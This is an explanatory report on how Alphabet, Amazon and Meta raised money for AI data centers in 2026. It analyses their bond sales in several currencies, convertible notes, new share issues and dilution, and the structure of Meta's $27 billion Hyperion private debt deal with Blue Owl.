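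Two American companies that sold 100-year bonds in 1997 show how differently such loans can turn out. Motorola was the last technology company to sell one before Alphabet, according to Matthias Schell, an analyst at the German bank LBBW. Motorola split in two in 2011, and in 2012 Google bought the half that made phones. The other half, Motorola Solutions, kept the bond and continued to pay its lenders, though it was much smaller than the company they had lent to.

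The department store chain J.C. Penney sold its 100-year bond at 7.625% and filed for bankruptcy in 2020, 77 years before the bond was due. An investor who held it from the start had by then collected about $175 of interest on every $100 invested. If those payments are discounted at 7.625%, the investor lost about 18% of the original investment, even if bondholders recovered nothing in the bankruptcy. Someone who bought the bond near face value a few years before the bankruptcy lost most of their money.

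### Alphabet's bonds in seven currencies

Alphabet's 100-year notes make up about 1% of what it borrowed in the bond market in 2026. Most of the sales below appear in deal notices from its law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, such as *Alphabet in Inaugural A$5.5 Billion AUD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026).

| Month | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| February | $20bn | Seven tranches, the longest due 2066 at 5.75% |
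| February | £5.5bn | Five tranches, the longest due 2126 at 6.125% |
| February | CHF 3.055bn | Alphabet's first Swiss franc notes |
| May | €9bn | Six tranches |
| May | C$8.5bn | Four tranches, at the time a record for a company in Canadian dollars |
| May | ¥576.9bn | Alphabet's first yen notes |
| August | $25bn | Ten tranches, the longest due 2066 at 6.5% |
| August | A$5.5bn | Alphabet's first Australian dollar notes |
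| November | €6bn | Seven tranches of 2 to 19 years |
| November | C$6bn | Four tranches |

The coupons on Alphabet's February and August dollar bonds show how much more expensive borrowing became. The February coupons come from Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) and the August ones from Davis Polk's *Alphabet $25 billion notes offering*.

| Dollar notes due | February coupon | August coupon | Rise, in percentage points |
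|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 3.700% | 4.625% | 0.925 |
| 2031 | 4.100% | 4.875% | 0.775 |
| 2036 | 4.800% | 5.450% | 0.650 |
| 2046 | 5.500% | 6.250% | 0.750 |
| 2066 | 5.750% | 6.500% | 0.750 |

The 2029 coupon rose the most, which suggests that higher interest rates in general were the main cause of the increases, though Alphabet's spread may have widened too. If lenders had mainly come to doubt Alphabet's distant future, the 2066 coupon should have risen more. By August, the 2066 notes bought in February were worth about 89 cents on the dollar.

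Alphabet's borrowing costs rose again in November. After a month in which its shares fell nearly 19%, it sold euro notes at clearly higher yields than in May, 金融界's *科技巨头继续密集“借钱”投AI* (2026) reported. On November 19 it borrowed another C$6 billion (US$4.19 billion) in Canada, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026). Both November sales were about a third smaller than its May sales in the same currencies.

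### Amazon's bonds

Amazon borrowed more than Alphabet, in fewer currencies and larger pieces.

| Date | Amount | In US dollars | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 10 | $37bn | $37bn | 11 tranches, the longest due 2076 at 1.30 points over US government bonds |
| March 11 | €14.5bn | $16.8bn | Eight tranches, the largest company bond sale ever in euros |
| May 12 | CHF 2.82bn | $3.6bn | Six tranches, the longest of 25 years |
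| June 8 | C$14bn | $10.0bn | Five tranches, the longest due 2056 at 1.10 points over Canadian government bonds |
| July 7 | $25bn | $25bn | Eight tranches, the longest due 2066 at about 1.25 points over US government bonds |
| September 9 | £4.25bn | $5.8bn | Four tranches, the longest of 19 years at a yield of about 6.7% |
| December 1 | $13bn | $13bn | Convertible notes due January 2030 at 0.75% |

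Amazon's dollar and euro bond sales in March together raised $53.8 billion. That beat the $49 billion record the phone company Verizon had held since 2013, according to IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026). Amazon borrowed partly to pay for data centers and partly to buy a large stake in OpenAI. Treasury & Risk (2026) reported that investors ordered about $126 billion of the dollar bonds, and Amazon raised more than the $25–30 billion it had first planned.

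Orders for Amazon's $25 billion bond sale in July peaked at $62 billion, half the March figure, according to *Amazon secures $25 billion for AI buildout as bond demand cools*. Demand was less than three times the size of the deal, compared with an average of about four times for highly rated dollar bonds that year. Amazon had also offered extra yield to attract buyers, which Gerut (2026), in *Amazon's $25 billion 'surprise' bond sale dangled extra yield*, called a warning sign about the AI boom. Demand had probably weakened, since Amazon offered more and still attracted fewer orders, although Meta's euro sale showed that order books are a poor measure of what investors think.

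People with knowledge of the July sale said that it completed Amazon's dollar funding for 2026 and that any further dollar sale would be opportunistic, according to Transport Topics' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale*. Amazon borrowed again five months later, using a different kind of debt.

A convertible note is a bond that the holder can exchange for a set number of the company's shares. Amazon's notes convert into 2.9306 shares per $1,000, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Prices $13 Billion of 0.75% Convertible Senior Notes Due 2030* (2026). Conversion is worthwhile only if the share price rises above $341.23, 30% above the price on the day of the sale. At $400 a share, the holder of a $1,000 note would get shares worth $1,172. If the price stays below that $341.23 threshold, the holder gets the $1,000 back in January 2030 and has earned only 0.75% a year in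 interest.

Buyers accepted a coupon of 0.75%, or $97.5 million a year, for the chance of that gain. Alphabet paid 4.625% on its 2029 dollar notes in August. At that rate, $13 billion of ordinary notes would have cost Amazon about $600 million a year in interest, so the convertible saves it roughly $1.6 billion by 2030. But Amazon is spending most of that saving, $1.39 billion, on capped calls, contracts that limit how much existing shareholders' stakes shrink if the notes convert. Amazon mainly gained access to funds that buy convertible notes, which it had not sold since the dot-com era, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Announces $13 Billion Convertible-Bond Sale for Debt, AI Infrastructure* (2026).

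### Why American companies borrow in francs and yen

These companies are trying to avoid what Amazon's July sale shows, that once the usual buyers of dollar bonds are near their limits, a company has to offer a wider spread to sell more. Suppose Amazon had borrowed in dollars the $36 billion it raised in other currencies, and this had added a tenth of a percentage point to the spread on all its dollar bonds that year. The increase would have cost it $62 million a year on just the $62 billion it did sell in dollars.

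Borrowing abroad also reaches investors who would never have bought the US dollar bonds. A Canadian insurer that owes pensions in Canadian dollars wants assets in the same currency, and few technology companies at home are highly rated. According to *Amazon issues record-setting Canadian dollar-denominated corporate bond deal*, Amazon borrowed until 2029 in Canada at 0.40 percentage points over government bonds. It paid the same spread on three-year US dollar notes a month later.

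The third reason is hedging. Foreign income offsets some of the currency risk on foreign debt, as it does for Meta, and the debt offsets some of the risk on the income. If the pound falls by 10%, Google's British revenue is worth less in dollars, but its sterling debt also takes fewer dollars to repay. This probably matters most for the 100-year notes, because banks rarely offer currency contracts that last nearly that long.

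A company that borrows in a foreign currency but wants to spend the money in the United States can use a currency swap. Amazon could give a bank the C$14 billion it raised in June and receive US$10 billion. The bank would cover the Canadian-dollar interest on the notes, and Amazon would pay the bank interest in US dollars. When the notes fell due, the two would return the original amounts, so a stronger Canadian dollar would not raise Amazon's costs.

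Because of the swap, a low foreign coupon saves less than it seems to. Amazon's Canadian notes due in 2036 pay 4.35%, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Amazon raises C$14B in record-setting Canadian maple bonds* (2026). A bank that takes over those payments charges a dollar interest rate in return, which is higher when dollar rates are above Canadian ones. The company saves money only if foreign investors accept a smaller spread than American investors would, after the cost of the swap. Without a swap, it keeps the low coupon but bears the risk that the foreign currency rises against the dollar.

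These other markets are much smaller than the dollar market, and demand in them can also run out. Amazon broke Alphabet's Canadian record of C$8.5 billion after a month. In *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first sterling bond sale*, Bahceli reported that Amazon's September sale drew orders of only 2.5 times its size, half the multiple Alphabet had achieved in February. Orders fell from around £12 billion to £10.65 billion when the banks narrowed the spread. Gordon Shannon, a partner at the bond investor TwentyFour Asset Management, took this as a sign that "demand is not unlimited".

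The European Central Bank warned in September that the hyperscalers could crowd out other companies in the euro bond market and raise those companies' borrowing costs. Amanda Lynam, chief credit strategist at Goldman Sachs, was more optimistic in May, saying that borrowing in many currencies was still in its "early innings", according to Swissinfo. The November sales fit both views, since Alphabet returned to Canadian and euro investors but raised less than in May.

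### Adding up the year

Published totals for these companies differ by tens of billions of dollars, mostly because they cover different months and currencies. At the end of November, Brill, the Invesco bond manager, put Amazon's 2026 borrowing at $63 billion in dollars plus about $36 billion in other currencies, Alphabet's at $45 billion plus about $35 billion, and Meta's at $25 billion. The dollar figures alone leave out about $71 billion of bonds in other currencies.

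Brill's figures also seem to stop around the end of September, although the article appeared two months later. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026) reports that Alphabet's accounts for the first nine months show $45 billion of dollar notes and $35.8 billion in other currencies, which nearly match Brill's figures. Brill's $25 billion for Meta covers only its April sale. Brill also wrote that Microsoft had issued no debt in 2026, but 金融界 reported on November 3 that the company had recently sold $25 billion of bonds.

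| Billions of dollars | Brill's count, all currencies | Sales through September | Sales from October to December 1 | Total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99 | 98 | 13 | 111 |
| Alphabet | 80 | 81 | 11 | 92 |
| Meta | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Together | 204 | 204 | 49 | 253 |

The later sales are Amazon's convertible notes, Alphabet's November notes in euros and Canadian dollars, and Meta's November notes in dollars and euros. They raise Brill's count by almost a quarter and double its figure for Meta. Amazon's dollar sales in March and July total $62 billion, which still differs from Brill's figure by $1 billion.

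Some counts of Amazon's borrowing start earlier. In June, Transport Topics' *Amazon Sells C$14 Billion in Bonds, Sets Canadian Record* reported more than $82 billion since the start of 2025, including $15 billion of notes from November 2025.

These totals include only new bonds, so they leave out bank loans and don't subtract repayments of old debt. Amazon's long-term debt grew by $107.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about $9 billion more than its bond sales in that time, so it must have borrowed elsewhere. It owed $68.0 billion on its senior notes at the end of 2025, according to the annual report on edgar.tools, and sold about 1.6 times that amount in new bonds in 2026.

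## New shares from Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet and Meta also used new shares to raise money they never have to repay. In June 2026 Alphabet sold $50 billion of new shares. In October Meta agreed to sell $37.5 billion of new stock, its first since 2013 (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*). The headline totals were much larger because they included shares the companies only planned to sell.

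### How much money arrived

| Shares | Amount | Method | Cash received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, common | $20.7bn | Marketed offering | All, in June |
| Alphabet, convertible preferred | $19.3bn | Marketed offering | All, in June |
| Alphabet, common, to Berkshire Hathaway | $10bn | Private placement | All, in June |
| Alphabet, common | Up to $40bn | Gradual sales at market prices | About $12.4bn by the end of September |
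| Meta, convertible preferred | $12.5bn | Marketed offering | All, around the end of October |
| Meta, common | $25bn | Forward sale | None at first; about $24.9bn due by November 19, 2027 |
| Meta, non-voting common | Up to $60bn | No terms agreed | None before 2027 |

The amounts are before fees. Alphabet's come from Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026). The planned total was $80 billion at launch. It rose to $84.75 billion when the banks set the prices, and to $90 billion when they used their options to buy more shares. *Alphabet Raises $84.75B in Record Equity Offering to Fund AI Infrastructure* (Marchetti, 2026) treats the $84.75 billion as money already raised, but that figure included the full $40 billion program of gradual sales, under which Alphabet had not yet sold any shares. Alphabet's accounts show $12.4 billion from new shares in the third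 quarter, presumably all from that program, since the other sales closed in June.

Meta's headline figure was $97.5 billion, of which only $12.5 billion was cash up front. Alphabet and Meta had therefore received about $75 billion of the $187.5 billion in the table, by these counts.

### How the sales work

In a **marketed offering**, banks present the company's plans to investors, collect orders, set a price, buy the shares and resell them. Alphabet's banks were Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley. Investors ordered more than the $30 billion on offer, so Alphabet sold $34.75 billion. The banks then had the option to buy up to 15% more at the same price, and they bought the full amount. Banks normally use this option only when the shares trade above the sale price, because otherwise they can buy them for less in the market. Davis Polk's *Alphabet $90 Billion Equity and Equity-Linked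 Offerings* ranks the marketed part as the largest sale of new shares by an already listed company in US history.

Alphabet sold $10 billion of shares to Berkshire Hathaway, the investment group that Warren Buffett built, in a **private placement**, which is a sale to a chosen buyer at an agreed price. Berkshire paid $351.81 each for $5 billion of Class A shares and $348.20 each for $5 billion of Class C shares, or about 28.6 million shares in total, according to Alphabet (2026). The Class A shares were about 1% more expensive because they carry voting rights that Class C shares lack.

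In an **at-the-market program**, banks gradually sell new shares on the stock exchange at the market price, and the company can stop at any time. Alphabet expected to use about $30 billion of its program for taxes on employees' share awards in 2026. When an award vests, Alphabet withholds enough shares to cover the tax, gives the employee the rest and pays the tax in cash. It now sells new shares to replace that cash.

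The $30 billion program also matters to investors, although Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* called it an administrative change and argued that only the other $50 billion of the original $80 billion mattered to them. Without the program, Alphabet would have had to use $30 billion of its own funds, which it can now spend on data centers. Existing shareholders also end up with a smaller part of the company than they would have under the old method.

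**Mandatory convertible preferred shares** pay a fixed dividend for about three years and then turn into common shares. Alphabet's will convert around May 15, 2029. The number of common shares an investor receives depends on the common share price at conversion. In this invented example, an investor buys $1,000 of preferred shares when a common share costs $100, and the upper threshold is $125.

| Common share price at conversion | Common shares received | Value |
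|---|---|---|
| $60 | 10 | $600 |
| $100 | 10 | $1,000 |
| $110 | 9.09 | $1,000 |
| $125 | 8 | $1,000 |
| $150 | 8 | $1,200 |

The buyer takes the whole loss if the share price falls and gives up the first 25% of any gain in exchange for the dividend. A holder of Amazon's convertible notes would get the full $1,000 back even if Amazon's share price fell, which is why those notes are debt and these shares are much closer to equity.

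Alphabet's two series of new shares still carry fixed costs. One pays 6.25%, according to its prospectus. If the other pays about the same, the dividends cost Alphabet $1.2 billion a year until 2029. Alphabet also spent part of the proceeds on capped calls, as Amazon did.

Meta used a **forward sale** for its common shares. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs arranged to borrow 40 million existing Meta shares and sell them to investors at $625 each, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026). Meta received no money at that point. By November 19, 2027, it must issue 40 million new shares to the banks, which will pay Meta about $622.50 a share and return the borrowed shares.

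This let Meta fix the price in October 2026 and issue the shares later. If its share price doubles before it delivers them, it still gets about $622.50 per share. A week after agreeing to the sale, Meta borrowed at up to 7.5% in the bond market. It probably plans to save most of the proceeds from the shares for 2027, when S&P expects a much larger cash shortfall.

Alphabet said it would use the money from its June share sales for general corporate purposes, including capital spending on AI infrastructure. Meta also listed general corporate purposes for the money from its preferred shares, so neither company has to spend the money it raised on data centers.

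### Meta's non-voting shares

Meta created a new class of shares so that it could raise the remaining $60 billion. After its new charter takes effect on January 19, 2027, Meta will give shareholders one non-voting Class C share for every share they own. This works like a two-for-one stock split. Someone with 100 shares worth $625 each would then have 200 worth about $312 each, half of them without a vote. Meta can then sell more Class C shares for cash, although it has agreed no terms and doesn't expect to start before the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026).

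Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) shows that companies belonging to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, approved the change in writing with 56.1% of the votes, so other shareholders had no say. One reason the board gave was that the change would let Meta raise capital, pay employees and buy other companies without diluting anyone's voting power.

This round of fundraising posed little threat to Zuckerberg's control of Meta. He holds 60.6% of the vote, according to *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026). If Meta sold the entire $97.5 billion as ordinary voting shares at $625 each, he would still have about 59%. Meta would have to sell roughly $750 billion of these shares to push him below half.

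The new class makes more difference to Zuckerberg's own wealth. He will be able to sell Class C shares without losing votes, which he cannot do with his present shares. Meta therefore signed an agreement with him, described in its *Form 8-K* (2026), that limits such sales. The agreement also allows further Class C dividends if the share price reaches targets the board called "extraordinary".

### What the new shares cost existing shareholders

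Dilution is the percentage by which each existing share's stake in a company shrinks when the company issues new shares. It equals the number of new shares divided by the total number of shares after the issue. If profit stays the same, earnings per share fall by the same percentage.

Alphabet had about 12.1 billion shares before its sale. Meta had about 2.56 billion, an estimate based on its votes. Zuckerberg's companies held 315.8 million Class B shares with ten votes each, which made up 56.1% of all votes, so there were about 5.63 billion votes. Zuckerberg held 60.6% of all votes. If nearly all of his votes came from Class B shares and he owned nearly all of that class, Meta had about 0.34 billion Class B shares and 2.22 billion Class A shares.

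The table uses an assumed sale price of $350 for every Alphabet share, close to what Berkshire paid, and $625 for every Meta share. It includes the preferred shares as if they had already converted at those prices. Alphabet's estimated yearly profit is $105 billion, four times its third-quarter profit. Meta's is $70 billion, four times its third-quarter operating income excluding the legal charge, taxed at that quarter's rate of 24%.

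| | Alphabet, sold in June ($50bn) | Alphabet, full plan ($90bn) | Meta, sold in October ($37.5bn) | Meta, full plan ($97.5bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New shares | 143m | 257m | 60m | 156m |
| Dilution | 1.2% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| Earnings per share before | $8.68 | $8.68 | $27.34 | $27.34 |
| Earnings per share after | $8.58 | $8.50 | $26.72 | $25.77 |
| Yearly interest on the same sum | $2.4–2.7bn | $4.3–4.9bn | $2.2–2.8bn | $5.7–7.3bn |

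The interest for Alphabet uses the coupons on its ten-year dollar notes, 4.8% in February and 5.45% in August. For Meta it uses the range on its November dollar notes, 5.85% to 7.5%. (The Class C dividend will double Meta's share count and halve the earnings per share, but it won't change the percentages.)

Bonds would have reduced earnings per share slightly more than new shares. Borrowing $50 billion would have cost Alphabet about $2 billion a year after deducting interest at the 21% federal tax rate. Its earnings per share would have been about $8.51, compared with $8.58 after selling shares. If Meta had borrowed $37.5 billion at 6.25%, its earnings per share would have been $26.62, compared with $26.72 with new shares.

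This advantage disappears if profits grow enough, because the interest on bonds is fixed. For Alphabet, the shares sold in June become more expensive than bonds once yearly profit passes about $170 billion, roughly two thirds above the figure used here. Meta reaches that point at about $81 billion, only 16% above the figure used for it. Meta's existing shareholders gave up more for each dollar raised, and if the AI spending succeeds, borrowing would probably have cost them less.

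### Why companies with high ratings sold shares

Axios' *Alphabet seeks $80 billion to fund AI buildout* (2026) found the sale notable because Alphabet had historically generated so much cash. Alphabet could also still borrow easily. Anat Ashkenazi, its chief financial officer, told investors in a presentation for the sale that Alphabet had $127 billion of cash and securities and $81 billion of debt at the end of March, and that its debt was just over $100 billion by June. She called the sale a "strategic proactive move" to keep Alphabet's finances flexible.

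Borrowing the $50 billion would have increased Alphabet's debt by about half in one week. Selling shares brings in the same cash and gives lenders more protection, because shareholders take the first losses. That helps keep the company's credit rating high, which holds down the interest on bonds it sells later. Alphabet plans to increase capital spending again in 2027, so a lower spread on future borrowing could save it a lot of money.

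The same argument applies more urgently to Meta, because S&P has set a limit on the debt it will accept at Meta's current rating. S&P expects Meta's spending to exceed its cash by $110 billion in 2026 and 2027, and the full $97.5 billion would cover almost nine tenths of that gap. Yet S&P gave Meta a negative outlook four days after the company announced the plan. Cash that Meta already holds probably reassures lenders more than proceeds from shares that it has yet to collect or may never raise.

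The usual objection to selling shares is that it can suggest managers, who know more about the business than investors do, think the share price is high or the outcome doubtful. If they expected AI to earn a great deal, they would want to borrow instead and keep the profits for existing shareholders. Selling shares can also be sensible insurance for managers who expect success but can't rule out failure. Alphabet's mix of bonds and shares looks more like insurance, since its existing shareholders keep nearly 99% of any gains after the June sale.

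Investors who bought the shares showed little alarm, and demand let Meta increase its common share sale from $22.5 billion to $25 billion within a day, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Eyes Record $97.5 Billion Equity Raise to Fund AI Expansion* (2026). Commentators writing for existing shareholders were more critical. Duprey (2026), in *Meta’s Unusual Stock Split Comes With a $60 Billion Twist*, warned that the plan would reduce each holder's share of future earnings. That concern is reasonable, but the dilution is only 5.7%, which one good year could offset. A larger worry is that Meta may sell more shares later, since it has said it expects to sell Class C shares "from time to time".

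Alphabet's shareholders also lost the benefit of **buybacks**, in which a company buys and cancels its own shares, leaving each remaining share with a larger part of the profit. Alphabet spent $346 billion on them over the previous decade, by Marchetti's count, but Rijo reported in November that it had stopped. At the average pace of about $35 billion a year and a price of $350, buybacks would have cut the share count by 0.8% a year. Two years without them would therefore affect earnings per share more than the June sale did. The cash stays in the company, so shareholders are better off only if the data centers earn them more than the buybacks would have.

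Amazon appears to have sold no new shares for cash in 2026. Its December convertible notes could convert into about 38 million shares, diluting existing shareholders by less than 0.4% before the capped calls reduce the effect.

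## Meta's Hyperion data center: how a $27 billion private debt deal works

In October 2025, funds managed by the private credit firm Blue Owl Capital took 80% of Hyperion, a campus under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana, and Meta kept 20%. Meta would still own the whole campus if it had sold bonds or shares to pay for it. The funds' vehicle borrowed $27.3 billion, which Fortune (2025) called the largest private debt offering ever. Meta will rent the whole campus and has promised to make up a shortfall if it leaves and the campus has lost value.

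The campus will use 2.064 gigawatts of electricity (S&P Global Ratings, *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*, 2025), about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce.

### Who does what

| Party | Role |
|---|---|
| Meta | Owns 20% of the venture, manages construction, rents the campus and guarantees part of its value |
| Blue Owl's funds | Own the other 80% through Beignet Investor |
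| Beignet Investor | Sold the bonds and owes the money to lenders |
| The venture and its local company, Laidley | Own the campus and hold its power contract |
| Morgan Stanley | Advised Meta and was the only bank selling the bonds |
| Pimco | Lead buyer of the bonds |
| BlackRock | Bought more than $3 billion of them |

Beignet Investor is a special purpose vehicle that owns a stake in the venture, which owns the campus. Beignet, not Meta, owes the lenders $27.3 billion. Meta owes the venture rent, and possibly a payment under its guarantee, and Beignet pays the lenders from its share of that money. Meta leaves the debt off its balance sheet, a judgment that its auditor, EY, accepted but marked as a critical audit matter, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026).

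Earthjustice, an environmental law group, drew public attention to Laidley when it asked Louisiana's utility regulator to investigate the deal. Its motion describes Laidley as the only company that signed the campus's power contract with the utility Entergy Louisiana. Meta's parent company guarantees the rent and other payments it owes under the deal with Blue Owl. The electricity bill is a separate obligation, which is one reason the change of owner matters to people outside the financing.

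### Following the money

Meta was preparing for a deal like this by June 2025, when it set aside $2.04 billion of land and unfinished construction to contribute to a venture with an outside partner, according to w.media's *Meta plans to sell US$2 billion data center assets*. Construction continued over the summer, and by October the site was worth much more.

Meta (2025) set out the next steps when it announced the venture. Meta contributed the land and works. Blue Owl's funds paid in about $7 billion of cash, and the venture then paid Meta about $3 billion. Meta received that money because it had put in more than 20% of the value. If W is the value of its land and works in billions of dollars, an 80/20 split requires

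(W − 3) / (W + 7 − 3) = 0.2

which gives a W of about 4.75. After the payment, Meta had $1.75 billion in a venture worth $8.75 billion, or exactly 20%. Its accounts at the end of 2025 valued the stake at $1.83 billion, so the estimate is close.

The $7 billion is much larger than the equity that other sources report because it included borrowed money. CRE Daily put the equity at $2.5 billion, and 李's *Meta为AI"烧钱"付出代价* put it at about $3 billion. Meta's announcement said that debt would provide part of Blue Owl's capital. If the funds contributed $2.5 billion of their own, the other $4.5 billion came from the bonds. The venture received all $7 billion as a cash contribution from its 80% owner. The equity and the bonds total just under $30 billion, which matches the figure in Bloomberg's *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt* (2025).

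The owners agreed to share about $27 billion of development costs in proportion to their stakes, so Beignet must provide $21.6 billion and Meta $5.4 billion. Beignet has a lot of money left for other uses.

| Beignet's money | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Bonds | 27.3 |
| Equity from Blue Owl's funds | 2.5 |
| **Total raised** | **29.8** |
| First payment into the venture | 7.0 |
| Rest of its share of development costs | 14.6 |
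| **Left over** | **8.2** |

Most of the $8.2 billion probably goes to interest. Meta's leases don't begin until 2029, so the lenders are paid interest from the money they lent until the campus opens. Interest on the bonds is $1.8 billion a year, or $6.3 billion over three and a half years. The remaining $1.9 billion can cover fees and reserves.

After that, the rent has to cover the debt payments. Meta has committed to $12.31 billion of rent for the first four years, or about $3.1 billion a year. As a 20% owner, it should get about a fifth of that back, leaving Beignet with $2.46 billion a year. Repaying $27.3 billion at 6.58% in 20 equal yearly installments takes $2.49 billion a year. Beignet's share of the rent nearly covers that but leaves nothing for Blue Owl's funds during the first term, so either the rent rises later or the first installments are smaller. The last bonds fall due in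 May 2049, about when a 20-year lease starting in 2029 would end.

### A four-year lease and a 24-year loan

Each building on the campus has its own lease, with a first term of four years and options to renew for up to 20 years in total, according to the first-quarter accounts of Meta (2026). Meta can leave after 4, 8, 12 or 16 years, and can leave one building while keeping the others.

The $27 billion pays for buildings and for long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, while Meta pays for the chips separately. This weakens the objection in the trade publication Capacity's *Meta’s $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) that the debt in such deals outlasts the chips, as Meta's 2065 notes will. The lenders' problem is that Meta has promised only four years of rent on a 24-year loan. With equal installments, Beignet would still owe $24.2 billion after those four years and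 $8.5 billion after 16 years.

The deal puts most of the construction risk on Meta. According to *Study*, by the investment blog findvalue23, Meta must pay full rent even if the buildings are late. It gets the money back gradually, as credits against later rent, so the lenders still receive their payments on time.

Meta also pays any construction costs above 105% of the budget. If costs rose by 20%, to $32.4 billion, the venture would cover the first $1.35 billion of the overrun, presumably split 80/20, and Meta would pay the remaining $4.05 billion alone. This makes sense because Meta manages construction and decides what to build.

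This protection has at least one gap. *AI烧钱开始涨价！Meta再融资120亿美元，借钱成本明显上升*, by 赵 at Wallstreetcn, describes the terms of a later Meta project in El Paso, Texas. Meta can end that lease without penalty if a severe accident causes a delay of more than 18 months, and the lenders have no direct pledge of the physical assets. Viviane Gosselin, an S&P analyst, called the El Paso deal almost a copy of Hyperion, so Hyperion's lenders probably face similar limits. If so, a storm or fire that wrecked the site before it opened would leave them depending mainly on insurance.

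### What Meta pays if it leaves

Lenders would not lend for 24 years against four years of rent without other protection, which Meta provided through a residual value guarantee. The guarantee set off a bidding war when Meta was seeking lenders in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

The guarantee sets a value for each building. If Meta ends or doesn't renew the lease, and certain other conditions hold, it pays the difference between that guaranteed value and what the building is then worth:

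payment = min(cap, max(0, guaranteed value − market value))

The max(0, …) means Meta pays nothing when the building is worth more than the guaranteed value. Meta called the payment "capped" in its announcement but gave no separate dollar figure for the cap. In its later accounts, it set the maximum at the full shortfall, so in practice the cap is the guaranteed value, which Meta would pay only if a building were worth nothing. For the whole campus, the guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion and declines over time.

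The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operations, which includes every date on which Meta can decline to renew. If Meta renews after year 16, it commits to renting until year 20, and four more payments of $2.49 billion would pay off the last $8.5 billion of debt with interest.

Suppose Meta leaves the whole campus in 2033, after one lease term, and the campus would sell for $15 billion. Beignet owes its lenders $24.2 billion. The guaranteed values below are assumptions, since Meta hasn't published the schedule. In the first column, the guaranteed value falls at about the same pace as the debt.

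| Billions of dollars | Guarantee covers the debt | Guaranteed value is too low | Conditions aren't met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed value | 25.0 | 21.0 | 25.0 |
| Market value | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Meta's payment | 10.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Sale price plus payment | 25.0 | 21.0 | 15.0 |
| Owed to lenders | 24.2 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Lenders' loss | 0 | 3.2 | 9.2 |
| Left for the owners | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

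In the first case, the formula has Meta pay min(25, max(0, 25 − 15)), or $10 billion. Together with the sale price, that repays the lenders in full and leaves $0.8 billion. The lenders would also be repaid in full if the campus sold for only $5 billion, because Meta's payment would rise to $20 billion. They are protected however far the campus falls in value, as long as Meta can pay and the guaranteed value stays above the debt.

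If the guaranteed value had fallen to $21 billion, the lenders would lose 13% of what Beignet owed them, or 38% if the conditions for the payment weren't met. The contract's conditions therefore deserve as much attention as the $28 billion.

These cases assume that the lenders are paid before the owners, as in Earthjustice's account. The size of the guarantee supports that assumption. If Meta could take 20% of the proceeds as a part-owner, Beignet would get at most $22.4 billion out of $28 billion, too little to repay its bonds even at the start.

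The guarantee seems to give Blue Owl's investors much less protection than the lenders, as one would expect for owners. A guaranteed value of $28 billion covers the $27.3 billion of bonds and leaves $0.7 billion for funds that put in about $2.5 billion. These published figures make it doubtful, at least early on, that the guarantee would return Blue Owl's investment with a profit, as Earthjustice claimed it would.

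Leaving would rarely be attractive for Meta. In the first case, it would pay $10 billion and give up the campus. Renewing at the same rent would cost it about $9.8 billion over four years, after it got back its own share of the rent, and it could keep using the buildings. Renewal isn't automatically better, because Meta would still face the guarantee at the next exit, but it has a strong reason to stay if it has any use for the campus.

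If the campus would sell for a high price, leaving costs Meta little and the lenders are safe even without the guarantee. The guarantee costs Meta the most when AI earns less than expected. Meta might then want to leave because it has too much computing power, but its rivals would probably have too much as well, and few buyers would pay a good price for a two-gigawatt campus in rural Louisiana. Meta carries most of Hyperion's residual value risk for 16 years, although Capacity wrote that the private partner carries this risk in such deals.

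Meta put its maximum loss at $45.99 billion at the end of March 2026. That figure is the sum of its stake, the first term's rent, its remaining construction payments and the entire guarantee. It exceeds the $27 billion cost of the campus because it includes rent, for which Meta gets the use of the buildings, and because it is calculated as if the buildings will be worth nothing after the first term. Meta considers a payment under the guarantee improbable. But if it had only a four-year rental, it would have about $12 billion at risk.

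### An A+ rating and a 6.58% yield

S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta's own AA-. According to Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that advised on the financing, the ratings are so close because lenders in this kind of deal depend more on the tenant's credit than on the local property market. A highly rated company leases the whole campus from a fixed date for as long as the bonds run, and adds a residual value guarantee or a full guarantee of the rent. Hyperion's lease is certain to run for only four years, so the guarantee has to protect lenders for the remaining 16 years until the bonds mature.

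The same dependence means the bonds can't be much safer than Meta. If Meta went bankrupt, it could fail both to pay the rent and to honor the guarantee. S&P's negative outlook on Meta is therefore bad news for Hyperion's lenders too, because a downgrade of Meta would probably lead to a downgrade of the bonds.

Yet the bonds paid 6.58%, or 2.25 percentage points more than US government bonds, while Meta's own bonds due in 2053 yielded 5.44%. The extra 1.14 points cost Beignet $311 million in the first year, which Meta ultimately pays through the rent. If Beignet repays the debt in equal installments from 2029, the extra interest totals about $5 billion. findvalue23's estimate of about $6.5 billion is too high because it charges one percentage point on the full $27 billion for 24 years, although the debt shrinks once the campus opens. With the installments included, one point costs about $4.4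 billion.

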